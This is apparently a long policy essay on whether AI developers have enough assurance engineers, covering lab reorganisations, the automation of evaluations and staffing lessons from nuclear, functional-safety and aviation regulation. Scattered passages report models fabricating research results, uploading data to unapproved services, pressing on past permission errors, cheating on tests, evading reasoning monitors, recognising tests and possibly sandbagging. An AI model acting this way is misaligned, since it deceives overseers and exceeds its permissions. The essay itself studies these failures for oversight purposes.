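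The nearest available figure for the group's size covers more than this one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 of its staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that about 16 of them remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI defended its safety record in a statement quoted by Goldman but gave no number of its own.

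The number of AGI safety researchers at OpenAI fell from 30 to 16 because people left the company, so OpenAI lost their capacity, at least until it replaced them. The reorganisation may only have changed whom the remaining researchers reported to. It is less clear how much assurance OpenAI lost, because these researchers mainly studied future systems and many may never have worked on a release. However, Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers had also developed some of the most effective ways of controlling current models.

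The closing of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is much weaker evidence. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company attributed the change to routine reorganisation. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that OpenAI said the staff would do similar work in their new roles, which it didn't disclose.

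OpenAI had described its mission alignment team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand its mission and the impact of AI. If that description is right, OpenAI could close the team without losing any tests. The team's name makes it easy to confuse with OpenAI's Alignment team, which does technical research and which OpenAI still listed in its answer to the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a news report on the closing, calls Achiam the former head of the Alignment team and quotes that team's job advertisement.

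A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team matters more for assurance, because this team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

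TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't dispute that it divided the work among senior staff. The disagreement seems to be about whether what remains is still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower role studying AI that improves itself. If nobody of similar experience took over the general part of Scandinaro's work, OpenAI now has less senior capacity for it, even if no one left the company.

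Other developers have also spread their safety staff across teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) mentions reorganisations at Google and Meta, and reports that the companies all prefer safety work to take place throughout the company. There is a reasonable case for this, since a central team can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on, and may see a model only after it has been built. Chen gave a similar reason for merging OpenAI's safety and research organisations in July 2026, saying that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

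Critics answer that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in company decisions. This seems right on staffing, because a team with its own budget can protect its members' time. If seven assurance engineers move to product teams and each ends up spending two days a week on ordinary product work, the company has lost the equivalent of 2.8 full-time assurance engineers, even though nobody has left and all seven still do some safety work. A central team can also lend its biology specialists to a difficult release and bring them back afterwards, which is harder to arrange when they work for different managers.

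Moving a reviewer can do more harm than moving a tester. A tester who sits beside the engineers may find a fault sooner and get it fixed the same day, but a reviewer who reports to the manager responsible for the launch has to tell that manager whenever the evidence isn't good enough. The company may have as many reviewers as before, but they will find it harder to stop a release.

OpenAI did delay a model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities soon after the disputed change to Preparedness, so somebody in the company could still slow a release. TNW points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. People still in the old team may also have done some of the work behind it, so later releases will be a better test of the new arrangement.

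### What Anthropic could afford

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering shows unusually clearly how much one developer could spend. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, thezvi reports. On June 30 it held $131.7 billion ($112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments) out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. It then raised another $81.3 billion in the public offering and $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*.

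Dividing Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff by Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 gives 2.2 percent, but the true share may differ because Olson published the count about six months before the date of the headcount. Anthropic may have hired many people in between, including safety staff.

The cost of hiring is easier to estimate. Suppose Anthropic hired another 119 assurance engineers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and overheads, about twice METR's highest advertised salary. They would cost $119 million a year, or about $60 million for six months. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The new engineers would have added about 0.7 percent to that. Even at $5 million each, they would have added about 3 percent.

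A lack of money is not a convincing reason for Anthropic to have a small assurance team. The company can't spend its cash freely. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. But 119 salaries would hardly affect whether it can meet commitments on that scale.

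This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose to have a small team, or even that its team is too small. A company that tried to hire 200 assurance engineers and found only 20 would have almost as much money left as one that never tried. Hiring experienced people from METR or AISI instead would leave fewer people outside the company to check its work.

The argument from choice is stronger when it concerns people Anthropic already employs. MATS found that developers fill many production safety posts from their own engineering workforce, so developers know how to make such transfers. Moving 1 percent of Anthropic's staff to safety work would add 53 people without outside hiring. They would need supervision at first, which would occupy about 18 seniors if each could supervise three people, as in the earlier calculation. Experienced software engineers should be able to work alone sooner than beginners,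 though. Managers would also be reluctant to give up these engineers, especially at a company with $6.6 million in revenue per employee. But whether to move them is a question of the company's priorities and doesn't depend on how many people are looking for jobs.

Developers also choose how much assurance work they create. The hypothetical company that was four people short could have closed the gap by releasing four models a year instead of six, which would have required 480 of its 540 person-weeks. A real shortage of engineers might therefore explain why a developer releases models slowly, but it can't by itself explain why a developer releases them before finishing the tests.

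Anthropic has sometimes accepted delay. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and The Indian Express reports that it postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. At the stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, NPR reports. These decisions cost money, which is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' view, that developers always put sales ahead of safety.

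thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company, but that other measures to slow development would have to apply across the industry. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases citing what competitors might do. A developer that waits for its assurance team may lose customers to one that doesn't. Each company is still making a choice, but the critics' complaint is therefore partly about competition. A single developer that doubled its assurance staff would still face the same pressure to release before they had finished their work.

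## The view that AI systems will do much of the work

AI systems already write test code, read logs and grade results, and some people expect them to do most of an assessment before today's junior engineers could become senior. If that happens, testing could take less time, making it easier for developers to finish before a release. Both the shortage that METR describes, in which vacancies go unfilled, and the safety shortfall that critics describe could then shrink without much hiring.

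The best argument for this view is the speed of improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's coding agents working on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Much of an assessment consists of jobs about this long, such as setting up a test machine or reading a batch of logs. A developer can also run more copies of an agent the same day it needs them, while a new engineer needs months or years of supervision.

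OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, more than half the daily cost of the hypothetical $1 million assurance engineer in the Anthropic example. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount.

People can greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. It put the company's overall speedup at about two times. The success of OpenAI's agents also depended heavily on the task. They succeeded 79 percent of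 the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that serves a model to users. An average across such tasks is a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular step of an assessment.

### The steps that AI already does

AI writes much of the code at some developers. According to Mint, Anthropic's prospectus gives Claude's share of contributions to the company's codebase as 90 percent in September 2026. That figure covers all kinds of code, but engineers who build test environments can use the same tools.

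Evaluators also use AI to read transcripts, as METR did when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning in 2025. METR reports that the review helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. More recently, evaluators have begun using agents to look for faults in the tests themselves. METR's *Notes* describes how Girit, Hariharan and Shor had investigator agents explore 19 tests of alignment, meaning how a model behaves, and 36 tests of capability. The researchers found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. An investigation like this might once have taken a careful senior reviewer weeks.

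Developers can also generate test scenarios without writing each one by hand. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes one method, OpenAI's "deployment simulation". Researchers take a sample of real conversations between users and a deployed model, and have the new model respond in place of the old one. For coding, they use real tasks from OpenAI employees. They then measure the share of tasks in which the new model did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", compare it with the older model's, and describe the worst cases in the system card. For GPT-5.6 Sol the rate was about one task in 400, and the cases included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

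Automatic grading can save a great deal of labour. At five minutes per task, a person would need 4,500 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to read all 54,000 coding tasks in OpenAI's later simulation for GPT-6 Astra. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, an accurate automatic grader would flag about 136 tasks, which one person could read in a day or two. Real conversations may also be harder for a model to recognise as a test than invented scenarios.

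The method covers only what users already ask for, though. If nobody has tried to use the older model to plan an attack on a power grid, the sample won't contain such a request, and an engineer still has to think of it.

Automatic grading also needs careful design. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* describes an AI grader that Google built while developing a plugin for coding agents. In a test with 11 prompts, the grader failed three runs that had met the criteria. It read only the agent's final answer, so when an agent checked a command before running it but didn't mention the check, the grader counted the check as missing. Google concluded that a grader has to see the tools and commands the agent used.

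Google also ran the tests in two versions. In one, agents carried out the task in an isolated environment, and in the other they only described their plan. When a permission error stopped an agent halfway through a task, its plan showed that it would have gone on without considering company policy or an administrator's approval. About half of Google's most important findings came from comparing the two versions. An AI system can run both as often as needed once somebody has thought of comparing them, but noticing that the first version could hide a fault was harder.

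### Whether AI can choose what to test

METR has tested whether AI can take over some of this judgement. Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements of AI capability in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes the new tasks that called for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

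How much this shows depends on the number of designs, which Newsroom America doesn't give. If there were five, and models produced useful designs 45 percent of the time, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no useful ones. With fifty designs, the chance would be the same if models produced useful ones about 6 percent of the time. METR's researchers were also judging work that might one day replace part of their own, and experts often disagree about which tests are worth building.

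The same account reports faster progress than the headline result suggests. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful or the two judgements covered different designs. Usefulness matters more to a short-staffed team, because a design that a senior engineer has to redo saves little time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks like these, where success is hard to verify.

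The way developers train models may explain part of this weakness. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it often is in assurance work. For example, AISI had no score to show that its old judgement about internet access had gone out of date. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

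Anthropic has measured judgement about safety research more directly with a benchmark called TASTE. It contains 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the model must pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with the preferred answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the comparison, scored 60 percent at its highest effort setting. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so this score is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

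But people were not very consistent either. Before the raters discussed their scores and set aside those they were unsure of, their agreement with other researchers was only 53 percent. Employers who want senior staff for their judgement may be paying for something senior staff can't agree on. That weakens the case for scarcity a little and makes it harder to train a model to have good judgement.

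### More code and more models to check

AI also makes more work for assurance engineers. According to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of useful work has probably grown much less. When Anthropic reported an earlier eightfold increase, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, it implied coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. But if reviewers have to read all the code, their workload grows with the amount of code rather than the amount of useful work.

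Even if AI-written code is no worse than human-written code, more of it means more faults. A team that makes 1,000 changes a month and reverses 20 of them would reverse 40 if it made 2,000 changes of the same quality. More faults would probably also go unnoticed.

AI-written code still needs review after it passes automatic tests. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark. For safety code, someone has to look for what the tests leave out, because an agent could write a monitor that passes them all and still ignores one kind of attack.

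Faster development can also bring more models. Infobae reports METR's estimate, which METR considered very uncertain, that about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from the company's use of AI. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that as new models arrive sooner, there is less time to verify that each one is safe before it helps build the next. New abilities also require new kinds of tests. METR (2026) has been exploring how to assess whether models are likely to take catastrophic actions, in addition to whether they could.

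The hypothetical company with six releases a year shows how these effects compare. Each release needs 120 person-weeks of assurance work, and the company's twelve engineers supply 540 person-weeks a year. Suppose that seniors do 40 of the weeks for each release and juniors do 80. Suppose also that AI takes over 72 of the junior weeks, and that seniors spend one week checking the results for every four weeks AI replaces.

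| Person-weeks of human work | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seniors, per release | 40 | 58 |
| Juniors, per release | 80 | 8 |
| Total per release | 120 | 66 |
| Total for 6 releases a year | 720 | 396 |
| Total for 12 releases a year | 1,440 | 792 |

If the company still makes six releases, its shortfall of 180 person-weeks becomes a surplus of 144. If it makes twelve, the shortfall grows to 252. In general, each release needs *W*(1 − *a* + *ra*) person-weeks, where *W* is the original amount of work, *a* is the share that AI takes over, and *r* is the number of person-weeks spent checking each person-week of work that AI takes over. Here *a* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.25. Even if checking took no time, making two and a half times as many releases would use up all the time saved.

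These numbers are only an illustration. Developers that improve their models twice as fast may not release twice as many, and they can reuse many tests. But the calculation shows that predictions about the shortage have to account for both the share of the work AI can do and the amount of work it creates.

OpenAI's records suggest that the second effect has been large so far. The human workweeks it documented on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The company hired some of the people and moved others from existing research. Growth picked up after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so part of the increase was a response to one incident. The workweeks were for research, and OpenAI doesn't say how many went into testing releases. Still, OpenAI has some of the best agents in the world, and it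 put many more people on safety while those agents were improving.

### Fewer juniors now and fewer seniors later

In the example, AI cuts total work per release by 45 percent but raises senior work by 45 percent. A developer could therefore need a smaller assurance team and still find it harder to hire enough senior engineers.

Interviews by MATS Research give some support to this pattern. Some teams at frontier developers said their ways of working had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers used AI tools much more effectively because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted what the AI wrote and built software that somebody later had to rewrite. MATS concludes that automation may raise the standard people have to meet.

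The evidence is thin because it consists of impressions from mostly senior people. It also describes AI tools as they were in late 2025. If newer models write well-designed code more often, a junior engineer who accepts their output will do less damage.

Demand for juniors hasn't collapsed either. MATS found that technical teams still strongly preferred "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, though interviewees expected to need fewer of them in a few years. When a reader asked how well MATS's predictions from 2024 had held up, the reply was that the predictions seemed right in direction but that MATS hadn't formally checked them.

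Seniors would also save some time if there were fewer juniors to supervise. With six releases a year, the company in the example needs 108 more weeks of senior work but about 10 fewer juniors. If supervising a junior takes 11 weeks of senior time a year, the time saved roughly equals the extra work. Managers would then see no senior shortage at first, and would have even less reason to hire juniors.

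The trouble would come later, when today's seniors leave. In the earlier calculation, the senior group grew by 30 percent a year if each senior supervised three juniors for three years. If each senior supervised only one, training would have to take one year to produce the same growth. AI might help shorten training by explaining unfamiliar code or inventing practice problems. But the first work a manager would hand to AI is reading ordinary logs, and people learn to notice misleading results partly by reading hundreds of them.

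A team could keep some of this work for training by having junior engineers grade a sample of runs before they see the AI's grades, then discuss the differences with a senior engineer. This would also show where the AI grader makes mistakes, but it costs more than having the AI grade every run.

Whether the loss of juniors matters depends on how soon AI can do senior work too. A simple model by Kwa, described in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. A junior who starts three years of training now would become a senior at the end of 2029, and if that forecast is right, the work would need many people for only two or three years after that. If the forecast is ten years too early, a field that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 would be short of seniors for most of those ten years. Training too many people would be a much smaller problem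 than having too few who can judge the most capable models.

### When a model assesses itself or its successor

A developer's best AI assessor is often the model it is about to release, or the one before it. Either may share training data, methods and blind spots with the model under test. Suppose that each of two AI reviewers misses 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of faults get past both, but if the second reviewer misses six in ten of the faults that the first one missed, 6 percent do.

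An AI assessor may also deliberately do worse work than it could, or misreport what it did. METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely for GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 Sol made up research results in some of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks.

Even slightly poor work is a serious problem for a team that relies on AI to build its tests, because a weak test can make an unsafe model look safe. If an agent writes a poor set of hacking tasks and the next model fails them, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model can't hack. An engineer could catch this by solving the tasks or by giving the same job to a model from another company, but both take some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

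Reading a model's reasoning is one way to detect such behaviour, but it may be getting less reliable. In August 2025 Cheng and Kwa of METR found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors that read their reasoning. A year later OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, but OpenAI said it took the trend seriously.

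Transformer reports that Astra also mentioned much more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model early, concluded that this made its results less informative. Using an AI assessor to run more tests doesn't solve this problem. If the model behaves well in 10,000 scenarios because it recognises all of them as tests, those scenarios show little more than 100 would.

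People can check an AI grader by reading a random sample of the runs it passed. If an engineer reads 300 of them and finds no missed faults, the rate of missed faults is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At five minutes per run, this takes 25 hours, which is a good use of an engineer's time. But in a simulation of 54,000 tasks, a 1 percent rate would mean about 540 missed faults, four times the 136 that a grader would flag at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. To show with the same confidence that the grader missed no more faults than it found, the engineer would have to read about 1,200 runs without finding a missed fault, which would take more than two working weeks.

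The check also depends on whether the engineer would recognise a fault. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that shared tasks and tools let evaluation builders concentrate on expert knowledge and validation. That seems a good way to divide the work with AI too, but experience matters most in validation. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. An AI system could have gathered that evidence faster, but METR would still have needed people able to judge whether to believe the system's interpretation.

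## The view that AI assurance should be staffed as aviation and nuclear power staff it

Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and chemical plants have for decades employed people to judge whether there is good evidence that a dangerous system is safe enough. Some writers think AI developers have been slow to learn from this profession. If they are right, part of the shortage exists because developers look for assurance engineers only among people who already work on AI.

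The most detailed criticism is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York study of safety cases for frontier AI. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers borrowed the idea in 2024, citing its record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record supports AI safety cases only if AI researchers also adopt the methods used in those industries, and they found that many of these methods had not been adopted.

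Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. The cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues think an AI developer's safety case should likewise cover earlier choices, such as whether to change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read.

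They also found errors in the arguments themselves. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results are enough. Another influential paper suggests that a reviewer should also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The UK Ministry of Defence had already reviewed and rejected that idea.

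An experienced safety engineer would probably notice the missing reasoning quickly, which is a good reason to involve one. The complaint about timing is harder to act on. An engine maker can trace a blade's strength to the choice of alloy, but nobody designs a model's behaviour so directly, and a developer may not learn what a training choice did until it tests the result. Feakins and colleagues call for closer collaboration between the two fields but don't discuss hiring. If developers followed their advice, they would need assurance engineers during training as well as before release, which would increase demand for them.

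Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly for "importing best practices from more mature industries". Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and product testing laboratories under controlled terms, and letting companies check their own work has gone badly in many industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists tools from nuclear safety and biosafety that might suit AI, including planned inspections and safety margins. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method that safety engineers use to trace how accidents could happen.

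### How nuclear licences secure competent staff

A company that runs a nuclear site in the UK needs a licence with 36 standard conditions, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces. Condition 12 requires the company to ensure that "only suitably qualified and experienced persons" perform duties that may affect safety. A "duly authorised person" must also supervise the most safety-critical operations, and the company must remove that person if ONR considers them unfit.

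ONR's *Licence Condition 12*, a guide for inspectors published in January 2026, explains how to check this. Each role that could affect safety should have a written profile that includes the competence required, and the company should be able to show that the person in the role has that competence. Inspectors look at training and assessment records. They also walk round the plant with staff, ask them to explain their jobs and compare the answers with the profiles.

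Under these rules, someone who doesn't yet meet all the requirements can work with restricted duties or extra supervision. A company can also excuse an experienced recruit from training, as long as it assesses the recruit to the same standard as everyone else. An AI developer could similarly let an aircraft safety engineer skip the course on hazard analysis but still require them to show that they can read an agent's logs.

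Condition 36 requires the company to provide "adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation, but doesn't specify how many staff. The company sets out the organisation it needs in a document called the nuclear baseline. According to ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), this should cover every role that could affect nuclear safety, including the people who write safety cases and the people who review them. It has to cover more than the minimum crew for the site. The company explains how many people it needs and why, allows for leave, training and sickness, and compares the result with the staff it has. Nobody may carry out an activity and oversee it at the same time.

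A company with too few people has to know where the gaps are, how it will fill them and how it will cope until then. It can recruit, move staff, use contractors, or reduce or delay the work.

The hypothetical AI company from earlier needs 720 person-weeks of assurance work a year. Each engineer works 45 weeks, so its baseline would list 16 engineers, but it employs 12. An inspector could see the shortfall from the baseline, even though the company advertises no vacancies. The company would then have to explain how it planned to make six releases a year with enough staff for only four and a half, and defend the figure of 120 person-weeks per release to someone outside the company.

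Filling the four posts would not be enough. ONR's *LC 36*, the April 2026 guide to this condition, tells inspectors to check that people can realistically do their jobs to the required standard. It also tells them to watch for signs that a company is unwilling or unable to pay for safety, such as persistent staff shortages or long appointments of people who aren't fully qualified. Inspectors should then find out whether these signs have another cause, such as a lack of qualified candidates. METR and the critics of AI developers disagree about whether the developers' shortages have such a cause. A nuclear inspector can ask for the records that would settle the question, but AI developers have so far kept theirs private.

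Condition 36 also covers reorganisations. A company has to classify each structural change by its importance for safety and justify the change in writing, and ONR can order the company to stop. Inspectors look out for large changes split into small ones. When OpenAI divided its Preparedness team in July 2026, outsiders were left to argue about whether the team still existed. Such a condition would have prevented that argument by requiring OpenAI to show who was taking over each part of the team's work before it divided the team.

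Another condition gives reviewers some standing inside the company. Each licensee must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of its operations. According to ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a licensee that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell ONR and give its reasons.

ONR's guides describe what inspectors should look for, so they show how the system should work but provide little evidence of how often companies fall short. The UK nuclear industry's own working group on the subject, described in Safety Directors' Forum's *Organisational Capability Working Group*, calls a lack of organisational capability a common theme in major accidents, citing Bhopal and Fukushima. Fukushima was a licensed nuclear plant in a country with its own regulator. A licence condition also can't produce engineers who don't exist.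 A company that can't find them has to do less, which would affect an AI developer immediately.

### How independence rises with the hazard

Many industries rely on automatic systems, such as a valve that has to open before a vessel bursts, to prevent accidents. The international standard IEC 61508 covers those that are electrical, electronic or programmable. Engineers first work out how much the system has to reduce the risk. In an example from IEC (2022), the body that publishes the standard, the system has to limit an accident that would kill one person about every 10 years to about once every 800 years, a reduction by a factor of 80. That puts the system at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four.

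The level also determines who may assess the work. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's requirements for the stage in which engineers design and build the system:

| Level | Factor by which the system reduces the risk | Least independent assessor allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | A person who did not do the work |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | An independent person or department, depending on the case |
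| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | An independent department or organisation, depending on the case |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | An independent organisation |

When there are two options, the stricter one is more suitable if the system is complex, the technology is new or the company has little experience with similar designs. All three conditions apply to frontier models.

A SIL applies to a single safety function, so a whole AI model can't have one. But a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests is a safety function of a sort. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra's refusals let 8.5 percent of requests through. On their own, they would reduce the risk by a factor of about 12, which would barely reach SIL 1 even before allowing for repeated attempts. To claim SIL 3 for all the model's layers of protection together, OpenAI would have to show that fewer than one dangerous request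 in 1,000 gets through.

Assessors also have to be competent. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide by the UK industry group The 61508 Association, says they must understand the work broadly and deeply enough to see what is missing, because the most serious failures tend to be in areas that nobody addressed. It also says the person with overall responsibility should be an expert who can think beyond the rules. This advice supports what experienced AI evaluators say about their own work, and it comes from people with no stake in the AI labour market.

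Staffing AI assurance this way doesn't require everyone on the team to be an expert. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* say that people have to be competent for their assigned tasks, and that someone who installs a pressure transmitter needs to be able to install one. An AI developer that followed this principle would require less expertise from the person who sets up a test network than from the person who signs the conclusions. If an employer can divide a job like the one METR advertised in 2024, it can hire from a much larger group.

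Checking evidence also takes far less time than producing it. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, estimates that one or two people typically need a few days to prepare a functional safety assessment and one or two days for the visit and interviews. They can work this quickly because they check a sample of the documents and the project team has already recorded what it did and why. If AI developers kept similar records, a small number of senior reviewers could cover many more releases.

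Practice is less strict than the standard. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many organisations discover late in a project that their assessors aren't independent enough, though Intertek sells independent assessments and so benefits from this concern. Nunns, in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, notes that the related standard for the process industries is more relaxed about independence. A company can choose which of the two to follow, and Nunns says that who does the assessment might depend on whether competent people are available in-house. A staff shortage can therefore weaken independence in an established profession too.

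### The FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised in this way, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the fleet, and the FAA didn't let it fly again until November 2020.

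An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel was also concerned that the FAA's oversight office had too few engineers. Staffing was therefore part of the cause, since a larger office could have kept more of the work, and an engineer who saw the whole design might well have objected to its dependence on one sensor.

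But several of the other causes were unrelated to the number of staff. In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported heavy pressure at Boeing to keep to the schedule and to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

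Even with another hundred engineers, the FAA would have had trouble assessing a system that Boeing had described to it incorrectly. Boeing itself had 1,500 qualified people, but they didn't have enough protection from the managers who controlled their careers.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that let the FAA approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them. The law also required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and authorised money to recruit engineers and specialists in how pilots behave.

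The Boeing case is a problem for anyone who offers aviation as a model of good staffing. AI developers that move their reviewers into product teams are adopting something close to the arrangement that failed at Boeing, without even 45 people outside the company who have a legal right to the evidence. External evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, so hiring more of them would not help if the developer left something out.

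### Europe's shortage of medical device certifiers

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices. After scandals such as the French breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2017. It required more clinical evidence for each device and required every notified body to qualify again under tougher rules. The regulation applied from May 2021, and certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024.

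In January 2023 the European Commission published figures showing that this could not work. Only 36 notified bodies had qualified. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but more than 20,000 old certificates would expire before then.

At that pace, about 260 certificates a month, replacing 20,000 would have taken until the middle of 2028. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, provided the manufacturer applied in time. Without the extension, hospitals could have lost access to devices that nobody had found to be unsafe.

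Here too, staffing was only part of the problem. Notified bodies needed more people with clinical and technical knowledge, who take time to find and train. But part of the shortage came from the rules, because qualifying a notified body took a long time, and the pandemic delayed the site visits. The UK's departure from the EU also removed British notified bodies. Manufacturers also applied late. Even if all 8,120 applications had been to replace old certificates, about 12,000 certificates would still have had no application for additional reviewers to process.

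The FAA and the European notified bodies both had too few people. The FAA let certification go ahead with less oversight, while the notified bodies made device manufacturers wait until politicians moved the deadline. A law that required an approved auditor to review every frontier model from a fixed date would probably lead to one of these outcomes if there were only a handful of auditors. Competition between AI developers would make it hard to keep them waiting as long as the device manufacturers. Accrediting auditors would help only if accreditation were quick, since it was one of the causes of delay in Europe.

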